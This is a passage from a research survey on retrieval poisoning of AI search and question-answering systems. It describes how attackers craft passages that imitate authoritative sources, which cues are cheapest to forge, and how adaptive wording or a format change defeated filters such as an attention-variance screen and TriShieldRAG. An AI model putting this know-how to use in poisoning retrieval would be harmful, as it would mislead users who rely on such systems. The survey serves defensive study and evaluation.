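Common scoring rules also discourage such reports. Bi and colleagues count a response as following the passage only if it leaves out the remembered answer, so a response that gave both years would fail, as it would under exact matching. A developer who wants the reader to report conflicts has to score whether it states the passage's claim accurately, whether it says where each answer came from, and which answer it recommends.

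## Attackers who imitate trustworthy sources

Most experiments so far have used false passages made without regard to how the reader model was trained. A real attacker can be adaptive, studying the finished system and tailoring passages to its defense.

### What the attacker knows, places and queries

According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an attacker needs a false passage that the search step will return, that leads the reader to the intended wrong answer, and that sounds natural enough to escape notice. Improving one of these qualities can make another worse.

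Researchers usually assume that the attacker can add documents to the collection but can't change the question, the honest documents or the reader's weights. They differ on what the attacker knows. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows the question, the type of search system and the subject of the collection. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the system and its documents. Both assume that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are false, because no defense can guarantee the right answer against a false majority without outside information.

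*RIPRAG* (2025) showed how an attacker can learn to write effective passages from the system's answers alone, by rewarding passages that make the system give the intended answer. This access is common, because anyone can question a public search assistant. If each rewording of a passage had an independent 5 percent chance of success, ten rewordings would give the attacker about a 40 percent chance of at least one success. Attempts on the same question are not independent, but a test that allows only one attempt still understates the risk.

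### Why a cheap cue stops working

Suppose that 60 percent of the true passages in a training collection and 15 percent of the false ones cite a named institution. A citation then multiplies the odds that a passage is true by 60/15, or 4, which raises a 50 percent chance of being true to 80 percent. A model trained on this collection will learn to trust citations.

Suppose that attackers write half of the false passages and always include a citation. The share of false passages with a citation rises to 57.5 percent, so a citation multiplies the odds that a passage is true by only 1.04, and a passage with a citation should get a probability of 51 percent. The reader will still give it about 80 percent, because its weights haven't changed. Retraining would teach the reader to ignore citations, but the attackers could then copy something else.

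A cue stays useful only if copying it takes more money or effort than the attack is worth. The table roughly ranks cues from easiest to hardest to copy.

| Evidence | What a forger has to do |
|---|---|
| Confident tone, citations, job titles, layout | Ask a language model to add them |
| Agreement among passages | Publish several pages and get the search step to return them |
| Details that fit together and fit known facts | Research the subject and avoid anything the reader can check |
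| High search rank | Beat honest sites despite the search engine's defenses |
| A site's real address and record | Build a record over years, or break into an existing site |
| The reader's own memory or calculation | Corrupt the training data, or pick a question the reader can't check |

A site's address is hard for an attacker to fake only if the search system reports where it found the page, since anyone can type a newspaper's name into a passage.

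Shen and colleagues built their defense, ReliabilityRAG, partly around search rank, because search companies have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. Manipulation may be getting easier, though. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) surveys techniques that publishers use to make AI systems cite their pages, and an attacker can use the same techniques.

A model can protect itself from misleading hints by doing its own calculations. On MIST, the benchmark that adds hints to questions, GPT-5.5 changed 0.7 percent of its correct numeric answers and 26.4 percent of its correct yes-or-no answers when given misleading hints. A model can often recompute a number, but many yes-or-no questions depend on facts it has to recall.

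### What authoritative style achieves

Sun and colleagues also broke down MIST's results by the form of the misleading hint. The table gives the correct-to-wrong rate (SC2W), in percent, before and after SCOPE, their preference training on matched pairs.

| Form of the hint | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with SCOPE | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B with SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 18.3 | 60.9 | 30.4 | 46.2 | 21.2 |
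| Retrieved document | 25.5 | 52.0 | 24.7 | 45.1 | 29.9 |
| Lecture note | 14.4 | 48.4 | 19.2 | 27.3 | 15.0 |
| Teaching assistant's note | 12.4 | 43.4 | 16.8 | 34.9 | 26.1 |
| Search snippet | 13.3 | 41.6 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 10.7 |
| Calculator note | 5.2 | 21.1 | 9.7 | 25.0 | 23.5 |
| Forum post | 2.6 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| User's belief | 0.0 | 14.3 | 6.8 | 37.2 | 24.7 |

Answer keys, retrieved documents and lecture notes misled Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.5 most. Answer keys and retrieved documents also misled Llama most, but a user's belief misled it more often than a lecture note did.

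On Qwen3-4B, SCOPE reduced errors most for the same three forms, by 27 to 31 points. Sun and colleagues interpret this as improved selective trust. But SCOPE also removed about half of the flips caused by a user's belief, the least harmful form, so it seems to have made the model less suggestible in general without teaching it to recognize borrowed authority.

An attacker can choose the most effective form. After SCOPE, Qwen3-4B flipped on 16.3 percent of questions overall but on 30.4 percent of those with an answer key, close to the untrained average of 35.0 percent. Llama flipped on 29.9 percent of questions with a retrieved document, compared with an untrained average of 31.5 percent. These figures are approximate because each form appears with only about 100 questions.

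*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) isolated style more carefully by changing who signed a misleading note and how firmly it was worded while keeping the rest of the paragraph the same. A hedged note from a fellow participant, placed after the answer options, raised one model's error rate from 0.9 to 6.6 percent. An assertive note from the session's organizer in the same place raised it to 49.9 percent. Adding a false rationale to the organizer's note and moving it before the question raised the error rate to 90.0 percent. A note from a named professor of the subject was about as persuasive as one from the organizer, so the signer's expertise seems to have made little difference.

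Presentation also affects deep-research agents, which search the web and write reports. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of agent and model. On average, they adopted false conclusions 61.0 percent of the time when the source had high authority and 46.2 percent when it had low authority. The gap between formats was larger, with 61.0 percent for documents presented as papers and 37.5 percent for social media posts. Papers usually contain more argument than posts, so some of this gap may reflect content.

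*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested seven models on images of news pages. The outlet's brand and web address changed how credible the models judged a page to be, while the author's name, an appeal to authority in the text and the page format mostly did not. An outlet's identity is a better cue to reliability than page format, but a forger could add a brand and web address to an image just as the researchers did.

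Several marks of authority may work through a shared mechanism. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) identified directions in the activations of a Qwen and a Llama model that made them follow the context more. A direction learned from one kind of cue, such as a credible source, also worked on prompts with other cues, such as cited evidence or consensus. If the cues are interchangeable, an attacker needs to fake only the easiest one. First-person confidence was an exception in Qwen, where changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" had almost no effect.

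These results seem to conflict with *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan et al., 2024). According to the summary in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Wan and colleagues edited passages and found that direct relevance to the question often influenced models more than scientific references or a neutral tone. But the misleading text in MIST and *Position Matters More Than Channel* usually addresses the question directly, so relevance varies little and style can have more effect. An attacker can easily write text that is both relevant and styled to look trustworthy.

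### Fixed tests of trained readers

MIST is a fixed test, meaning that nobody adjusted its false text to the model being tested, and Sun and colleagues say that their setting is not a security one. SCOPE's results therefore don't show how the trained models would perform against someone trying to defeat them.

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer to real attacks by giving models false notices, such as demands for payment, and simulated tools for acting on them. Each model first rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale, then received a request to act on it. The five models still acted on between 27 and 99 percent of the notices they rated 3 or lower. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the ratings but did not reliably prevent harmful actions, so a model can recognize an imitation and still act on it.

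The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the requested action. They tested the models on attacks adapted from fact-checked claims and scam text messages, none of which had appeared in training. The fine-tuned models took fewer harmful actions when they had to rate credibility first. Without the rating, the protection was weaker, and Llama's varied between training runs. Performance on some legitimate tasks also fell, by an amount that depended on the model. This is useful evidence of protection against real deception, but the original claims and messages were meant to fool people, not these two models.

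Few, if any, adaptive tests exist for readers trained to discount false passages. This is a serious gap, because a defense can do very well against fixed attacks and fail completely when the attacker adapts. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tested a layered defense outside the reader. The defense cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 79 to 1 percent over 100 questions, and all of the reduction came from its first layer. After a small change to the format of the false documents, with their claims unchanged, that layer blocked none of 500 documents, and the remaining layers gave no protection.

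### Filters against attackers who know them

Some filters that screen passages before the reader answers have faced adaptive attacks. They provide indirect evidence about what a trained reader might withstand.

Choudhary and colleagues' filter uses attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that indicate how much each word it writes draws on each word of the input. The filter adds up the attention that the answer pays to each passage and expresses it as a percentage of the total for all passages. If ten passages influence the answer equally, each scores 10. If one false passage scores 28 and the other nine score 8 each, the variance is

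$$\frac{(28-10)^2+9\,(8-10)^2}{10}=36$$

If the variance is above the threshold of 26.2, the filter removes the highest-scoring passage. It repeats this until the variance falls below the threshold or it has removed as many passages as it assumes an attacker could have placed.

With one false passage in ten, fixed attacks succeeded up to 88.2 percent of the time without a defense. With the filter, they succeeded 4.8 to 6.6 percent of the time on average, depending on the question set. The filter also lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percent on average when there was no attack.

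An adaptive attack succeeded up to 35 percent of the time by searching for wording that misled the reader model while spreading its attention more evenly. Choudhary and colleagues tested only 20 questions per dataset, so the margin of error on that figure is about 20 points either way. They consider the attack impractical at scale because it takes up to 10,000 seconds (under three hours) per question and requires access to the model's internals and the exact text of the other passages. But an attacker who cares about one valuable question could wait that long. The required access is a bigger obstacle, though less so when the reader is an open-weight model.

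The filter can also remove good evidence, because it relies on at least two honest passages supporting the right answer. If only one of ten passages gives the footbridge's opening year, the answer will depend heavily on that passage, and the filter may discard it.

ReliabilityRAG makes style less useful to the attacker because its checker receives only the answers drawn from the passages. An answer of 1959 contradicts an answer of 1973, however authoritative either passage sounds. Shen and colleagues argue that an attack with a particular goal has to produce an answer that differs from the one the honest passages give, which seems right for short factual answers.

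The guarantee covers attackers who try to confuse the checker, but only if the checker's error rates stay low enough. With eight true passages, when the checker wrongly reports contradictions between true answers at close to the 6.25 percent limit, the guarantee holds only if the checker misses at most about 14 percent of the contradictions between true and false answers. The checker's error rate on the earlier difficult test is about twice that, so the guarantee might not cover an attacker who found similarly difficult wording.

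RAGSentinel looks for false passages in the internal representations of a separate model, called an encoder:

1. The encoder processes the question alone, then the question with each passage, and the system records how each passage shifts the encoder's internal representation.
2. The system subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the shared topic.
3. It finds a center for the remaining shifts that a minority of passages can't move very far.
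4. It discards passages that are far from this center or from their nearest neighbors, and gives the reader at most half of the original passages, rounded up.

For ten passages, this takes eleven encoder runs and one reader run. Quan and colleagues prove that the system keeps only honest passages if they form a majority and the encoder separates them clearly from the false ones. They report that the defense withstood three adaptive attacks by an attacker who knew the whole procedure.

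That attacker could not run the encoder. The encoder can be any standard open-source model, so an attacker could try passages on several likely candidates, which would be a harder test of the method. Quan and colleagues write that changing the text cannot erase the trace a false claim leaves in the encoder, but they acknowledge that some false documents may not be separable. The method measures distance from the majority, so a correct report of a recent change could look like an outlier among outdated pages.

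### Training against an opponent

A developer can also train the reader against an opponent that keeps changing. RAAT, the adversarial training method by Fang and colleagues, only chooses the most harmful of four prepared versions of each question. Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ATM*, trained an opponent to write new false passages. They began by fine-tuning the reader, Llama-2-7B, on questions with retrieved passages. Each round then had these steps:

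1. The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, writes several false passages for each question, using a retrieved passage as a model.
2. The method measures how improbable each false passage makes the right answer for the current reader.
3. DPO trains the attacker to prefer the most harmful passage over the least harmful one.
4. The new false passages join the retrieved ones in random order, and the reader trains to give the right answer anyway.

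The reader's loss in the last step is

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}+\alpha L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the right answer. The second penalizes the reader if the false passages change its predictions for the answer, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.2.

Each test question came with five retrieved passages and five false ones. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that readers answered exactly, for each language model that wrote the false passages.

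| Reader | Mixtral-8x7B | Mixtral-8x22B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.6 | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| After the initial fine-tuning | 46.3 | 48.0 | 41.4 |
| After one round | 49.5 | 49.8 | 43.7 |
| After two rounds | 54.2 | 52.8 | 44.1 |
| After three rounds | 53.7 | 54.3 | 46.3 |
| Yoran and colleagues' 13B reader | 47.3 | 53.5 | 49.1 |

In the main test, with Mixtral-8x7B, the initial fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 23 points and the opponent added at most 8 more. When Llama-3-70B wrote the false passages, the opponent added at most 5 points. The reader by Yoran and colleagues, which is larger but was trained without deliberately false passages, did better in that test.

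The gains also varied by dataset. On TriviaQA, the opponent added at most 2 points, and RAAT scored slightly higher than ATM. On PopQA, which was not in the training data, accuracy was 34.1 percent before the first round and 42.1, 37.6 and 40.2 percent after the first, second and third rounds, so more rounds did not reliably help.

Much of the benefit depended on the second term of the loss. Without it, three rounds raised accuracy on Natural Questions only from 46.3 to 48.1 percent. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, accuracy fell below its starting point, to 41.7 percent. The term teaches the reader to answer as if the false passages were absent, which works when the remaining passages contain the answer but can't help much when every retrieved passage is false.

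None of these results comes from an adaptive test, because the models that wrote the test passages followed a fixed prompt and were never trained against the finished reader. Zhu and colleagues do report that the right answer became less probable from round to round when the reader was given only a passage by the current attacker. They take this as a sign that the attacker was improving. It also suggests that the reader was not improving as fast, although it had no honest passage and could rely only on its memory.

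The simulated attacker differs from a real one in three ways. It was rewarded for making the right answer less likely, which confusing text can do, whereas a real attacker usually wants readers to believe one particular falsehood. The researchers inserted its passages directly, so the passages didn't have to rank in search results. It also had no incentive to imitate a known publisher or build up a site's reputation.

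*Context-attended Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multi-step Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to systems that search several times before answering. A reward model scores each answer for accuracy. The method revises the misleading text to lower this reward, guided by written criticisms called "text gradients". Reinforcement learning then trains the system on the revised text to raise the reward again. The two steps alternate, moving from easy examples to hard ones.

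Ren and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in several noisy settings. Unlike a fixed training set, the opponent can adapt to the reader's current weaknesses. But it can exploit only the weaknesses that its revisions reach and the reward model detects. For example, if it never forges a publisher's name, the reader isn't trained to doubt forged names.

To test whether such training works against real attackers, a developer could freeze the trained reader model and have someone else build a new attacker with a different language model. The developer should report the attacker's success rate for different numbers of attempts. The test should also include true passages in the same authoritative styles, because the reader model could otherwise pass by discounting anything that looks like a newspaper report or a scientific paper.

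## Testing whether the skill carries over to new material

Developers usually test a trained model on questions it hasn't seen. But those questions often come from the same collection as the training questions, with false passages made by the same generator and mixed in at the same rate. A good score then shows only that training worked on that material. In use, all of these change at once, and if the model fails, the developer can't tell which change caused it, so it's better to test one change at a time.

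### Seven changes to test separately

The starting point is an ordinary test on held-out questions. Each further test differs from it in one respect.

| What changes | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Train on one trivia collection, test on another | The reader learned the form of the questions or answers |
| Subject | Geography to medicine | The reader relies on knowledge it has only for some subjects |
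| Generator | A different language model writes the false passages | The reader recognizes the first model's style |
| Kind of falsehood | Swapped years to false claims about causes | The reader learned to spot one type of error |
| Share of false passages | One in four to three in four | The reader learned a base rate or follows the majority |
| Number of passages | Four to twenty, with the same share false | The reader loses track of the evidence in long inputs |
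| Origin | Synthetic passages to real false web pages | The synthetic passages lack something that real ones have |

The last change is the hardest to isolate, because real pages also differ from synthetic ones in length, subject and style. A developer can reduce the problem by generating, for each real page, a synthetic passage of about the same length that gives the same wrong answer.

Accuracy scores from different tests are not directly comparable, since one test may have harder questions. The developer should also run the baseline that was fine-tuned without false passages on every test, and compare the trained model's gains over that baseline. If training adds 20 points on the original test and 5 on the new one, three-quarters of the benefit did not carry over. The developer should still report results for resistance and correction questions separately.

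### New question sets

For the partly relevant contexts, *Resisting Contextual Interference* trained Knowledgeable-R1 on HotpotQA, then tested it on two other sets of multi-step questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the Qwen reader beat GRPO by 3.6 points, as large a lead as on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, Qwen's lead nearly disappeared, and Llama scored 1.9 points below GRPO.

The published results can also be split by whether the untrained model could answer the question without passages. The "not known" columns below are calculated from the other results, and all figures are percentages.

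| Test and model | Known, GRPO | Known, Knowledgeable-R1 | Not known, GRPO | Not known, Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen | 55.4 | 66.7 | 26.6 | 27.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama | 68.9 | 81.7 | 33.8 | 35.7 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen | 45.3 | 67.0 | 10.3 | 9.5 |
| MuSiQue, Llama | 61.7 | 71.1 | 13.6 | 11.0 |

The tendency to keep a remembered answer carried over in all four cases, with gains of 9 to 22 points. But the models could answer only 4 to 6 percent of the MuSiQue questions from memory, and on the rest Knowledgeable-R1 did slightly worse than GRPO. Llama's loss of 2.6 points was measured on well over 2,000 questions, so it is probably not due to chance in which questions were tested, although another training run might give a different result. The loss looks like overcorrection that appeared only on unfamiliar questions.

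These tests change the question set, but they say little about false sources, because the unhelpful passages in all three collections are only distractors.

### More false passages, and a larger share of them

The same study trained both Knowledgeable-R1 and GRPO on mixtures with progressively fewer false contexts. On false test contexts, Knowledgeable-R1's lead over GRPO shrank from 17.0 points when half the training contexts were true to 9.3 points when 75 percent were and 3.0 points when 99 percent were. The percentages suggest that the 3-point lead amounts to 18 of 594 questions.

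This experiment tests how much false material training needs, not whether a trained reader stays accurate when the share of false material changes. If each prompt has a single context, the developer can answer the second question without a new test, because accuracy on any mixture is the average of the scores on true and false contexts, weighted by their shares. If a prompt has several passages, the share of false ones can change how the reader treats each passage, so the developer has to measure that effect.

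Another test increased the number of misleading passages from one to eight. Knowledgeable-R1's accuracy fell only from 43.9 to 40.1 percent, and GRPO's from 26.9 to 25.4. The scores with one passage equal those in the main test on false contexts, so the share of misleading passages was probably 100 percent throughout.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied the share of false passages in the prompt, using models without special training. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 100 questions about common misconceptions, each time with three passages. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly without passages.

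| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The first row is surprising because GPT-4o lost 28 of its 74 right answers when every passage came from Wikipedia, and only 14 more when all three passages were replaced with false ones. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically retrieved passages were noisy or incomplete, and the confidence ratings support this. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with only Wikipedia passages. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with Wikipedia passages must have averaged below 0.4. Many of them were probably statements that the passages didn't settle the question, which is a different failure from repeating a falsehood.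 A test of false passages therefore needs a condition with only true ones, to separate the errors caused by misinformation from those that retrieval causes anyway.

Three of GPT-4o's answers changed when the number of false passages rose from zero to one, and three changed when it rose from one to two. These are too few changes to locate a threshold at which false evidence determines the model's answers.

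A system separate from the reader may handle a larger share of unreliable documents better. Jiang and colleagues increased that share and found that two earlier methods, CrAM and Exclusion, lost much of their accuracy. Their own method, ReliableRAG, scores individual statements and stayed fairly stable. They attribute this to its ability to keep the true statements in a document that also contains false ones. A model generated the credibility scores in that experiment, so the result also depends on how accurately that model scores new material.

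### What SCOPE's outside tests resemble

Sun and colleagues tested SCOPE, their preference training on matched pairs, on 300 items from each of three outside benchmarks. None of these items were used in training. The table gives percentages before and after SCOPE.

| Test | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| GSM-IC, accuracy | 98.3 to 99.7 | 80.7 to 90.7 |
| GSM-Plus, accuracy | 84.0 to 87.3 | 64.0 to 66.0 |
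| Sycophancy, accuracy | 57.0 to 60.3 | 53.0 to 53.3 |
| Sycophancy, follows the user's view | 18.0 to 18.0 | 14.3 to 14.0 |

GSM-IC adds an irrelevant sentence to a school arithmetic problem, such as the shopkeeper's age in a problem about the price of apples. The model has to leave the sentence out of its calculation, but the sentence isn't false. GSM-Plus alters the problems themselves, and the model should accept the altered text as true, so neither task resembles judging whether a retrieved source is right.

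The sycophancy items are closer, because in them a user states a belief that may be wrong. SCOPE hardly changed how often either model followed that belief. Qwen's accuracy gain of 3.3 points amounts to 10 questions, and a language model graded the answers.

The only large gain is Llama's 10 points on GSM-IC. Llama reached 90.0 percent on that test after training only on misleading hints, the same training that made it avoid correct hints on MIST. A high GSM-IC score evidently doesn't show whether a model trusts context selectively or is suspicious of it in general. None of the three tests requires the model to learn a fact from a source, so the results are better evidence that SCOPE did not damage arithmetic than that it transfers by teaching the model when to rely on context, as Sun and colleagues conclude.

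### Health misinformation

Health questions can test whether the skill carries over to a new subject and to false passages made in a different way. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) used two collections from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. One has 22 usable questions on COVID-19 treatments, and the other has 27 on general health, such as whether duct tape removes warts. Assessors had already labeled real web pages for each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added six kinds of machine-written false documents and gave models one document at a time.

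The table shows how often GPT-4.1's answer agreed with the medical evidence when the user asked a neutral question.

| Document | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Helpful page | 98.2% | 95.3% |
| Harmful page from the web | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| Harmful page, paraphrased by a model | 62.9% | 83.4% |
| Harmful page, rewritten by a model | 60.7% | 86.0% |
| Helpful page with its claims inverted | 34.5% | 78.8% |
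| New text modeled on harmful pages for other questions | 20.5% | 59.6% |
| New text modeled on harmful pages for the same question | 6.1% | 39.9% |
| New text written from the question and a wrong answer | 4.4% | 19.2% |

On general health questions, GPT-4.1's score ranges from 4 to 63 percent depending only on how the false document was made. Its score on real harmful pages falls in the middle, so synthetic passages can be either too easy or too hard. A developer who tested a trained reader only on paraphrased pages could easily think it robust. GPT-5, the newest of the six models in the study, followed a similar pattern, scoring 43.4 percent on real harmful pages and 2.6 percent on text written from scratch.

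Amirshahi and colleagues think the paraphrased and rewritten pages misled the models less because they sounded less natural and inherited the limits of the originals. But the originals did more harm despite those limits. The model that rewrote the pages may have softened the false claim so much that some passages no longer support the wrong answer. Text written from scratch answers the question directly, whereas a real page may mention the treatment only in passing.

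The subject of the documents also seems to matter. GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate on both collections without documents, but harmful pages misled it much less about COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models especially hard against pandemic misinformation. If so, a model that passes a COVID-19 test may still fail on ordinary remedies. However, the COVID-19 pages came from news sites and the others from a general web crawl, so the type of page may also explain the difference.

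The study also gave GPT-4.1 pools of ten text segments. It answered nearly every question correctly when eight segments were helpful and two were harmful. With two helpful segments and eight written from scratch to mislead, it was right on 4 percent of the general health questions, even when the user's wording leaned toward the right answer. The majority segments always came first, so the share of helpful segments and their position changed together. Position is probably the smaller influence. In a separate test with one helpful document and one written from scratch to mislead, accuracy was 39.1 percent with the helpful document first and 45.0 percent with it second.

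None of these models was trained specifically to discount unreliable sources. Their results show which changes a test of a model with that training should include, and how much a single change can move a score.

### Trained readers and real falsehoods

Few studies have directly tested trained readers on false pages from the open web. Huang and colleagues came close with false posts from Reddit, where their training greatly raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy. But the training data included other questions from the same Reddit collection, so the result shows that training on real falsehoods helps with similar ones, but not whether training on synthetic ones would have helped too.

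Kanaan and colleagues trained models on generated notices and found that this gave some protection against real scams and false claims. They also trained a control model on genuine notices alone, with the same budget, which helps separate the effect of learning to distrust false notices from that of learning the task. Their models decided whether to act on a notice, so the result applies only indirectly to answering questions.

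The same study shows that comparing synthetic with real misinformation can be misleading, because text generated to mislead may be true. On a seven-point scale, Llama-3.1-8B rated credible news 2.18 points above real fact-checked falsehoods, but it rated genuine information only 0.38 points above generated narratives. The smaller gap is not good evidence of a weakness against machine-written falsehoods, because the model had good reason to rate most of the narratives as credible. Two annotators examined 150 of them and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The generator was instructed to write misleading text, but a second model then selected the narratives that sounded plausible, and most of those were true.

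To keep the model from recognizing real falsehoods from published fact-checks, a developer can use claims that first appeared after its training cutoff.

### Controls for shortcuts

A reader model can pass all seven tests by relying on a cue that happens to accompany false passages in every test, such as the traces that synthetic methods leave. The following controls change the cue without changing whether the passage is true. They work best on facts the model can't recall, because otherwise it can answer correctly from memory, which hides its reliance on the cue.

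The first is to swap source names. Each true and each false passage appears once under a newspaper's name and once under an anonymous forum's. Say the reader accepts answers at these rates:

| Passage | Newspaper | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | 60% |
| False | 45% | 15% |

Changing the source's name shifts acceptance by 30 points, and changing whether the passage is true shifts it by 45. Some effect of the name is reasonable if newspapers are more accurate in the collection the reader will search. The effect is worrying when the name matters more than the content on questions that the content could settle.

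Another control is to rewrite the true test passages in the style of the false ones, as a developer can also do with training passages. If the reader accepted 90 percent of the originals but accepts only 65 percent of the rewrites, it is rejecting some passages for their style. People should check a sample of the rewrites first, since rewrites that have lost the answer would cause the same drop. MIST avoids part of this problem with its matched hints. Kanaan and colleagues instead removed cues from real claims, deleting quotations, attributions and the names of American politicians. The models' credibility ratings separated true claims from false ones about as well as before.

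The developer already needs questions whose answers have changed to test for overcorrection, and can also use them to test whether the reader takes dates into account. For example, two passages name different mayors of a town, one dated 2024 and the other 2026, and the question asks who is mayor now. If the developer swaps the dates, the reader's answer should change. If it doesn't, the reader is probably relying on its memory, the order of the passages or their wording.

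### How many questions a test needs

When two models answer the same questions, the comparison depends only on the questions where one is right and the other wrong. Let *p* be the share of questions whose outcome changes and *g* the net gain. The approximate number of questions needed is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p-g^2)}{g^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level. The 0.84 gives 80 percent power, so the test would detect a real gain of this size four times out of five.

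If 9 percent of outcomes change and the gain is 4 points, the test needs about 435 questions. About 39 outcomes would change, 28 for the better and 11 for the worse. These are roughly the proportions from SelectBench, where 21 items improved and 8 got worse. SelectBench's 325 test items give a power of about 68 percent, so a test of that size would miss a real 4-point gain about one time in three.

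Several things raise the number:

- More changes in both directions make a gain harder to see. If 20 percent of outcomes change, the same 4-point gain requires about 975 questions.
- Running all seven tests in the plan gives seven chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent level by seven raises the requirement to about 690 questions per test.
- If only 30 percent of the questions are correction questions, a test with 435 of those needs 1,450 questions in total.

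The sample size in the formula is the number of independent questions. Amirshahi and colleagues tested 229 documents of each generated kind on general health, but these covered only 27 questions, and a model that has learned the correct answer about duct tape will tend not to be misled by any document about it. If results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 229 documents provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The study's margins of error match a calculation that treats every document as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

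The developer also can't use more questions to measure how much the results would change if the model were trained again. To measure that, the developer has to repeat the training, ideally at least three times.

### A checklist for reading a published claim

- Find out which of the seven things differed between training and testing. If none did, the claim covers only the training collection.
- Check whether an outside benchmark contains any false sources. Irrelevant sentences and altered arithmetic problems do not count.
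- Look for a baseline with the same model, fine-tuned without false passages, and for one with a warning in the prompt.
- Look for separate results on correct passages that contradict the model's memory.
- See whether the test includes prompts in which every passage is false, and prompts in which every passage is true.
- Find out who made the false passages, and whether people checked that they were false and that the true ones supported the answer.
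- Count the distinct questions, the outcomes that changed, the comparisons and the training runs.
- Check which questions the headline number covers. The abstract of *Resisting Contextual Interference* gives a gain of 22.89 percent in counterfactual scenarios, but that average includes only questions the model could already answer without passages. Over all the questions with false contexts, the average gain over GRPO was 12.7 points.
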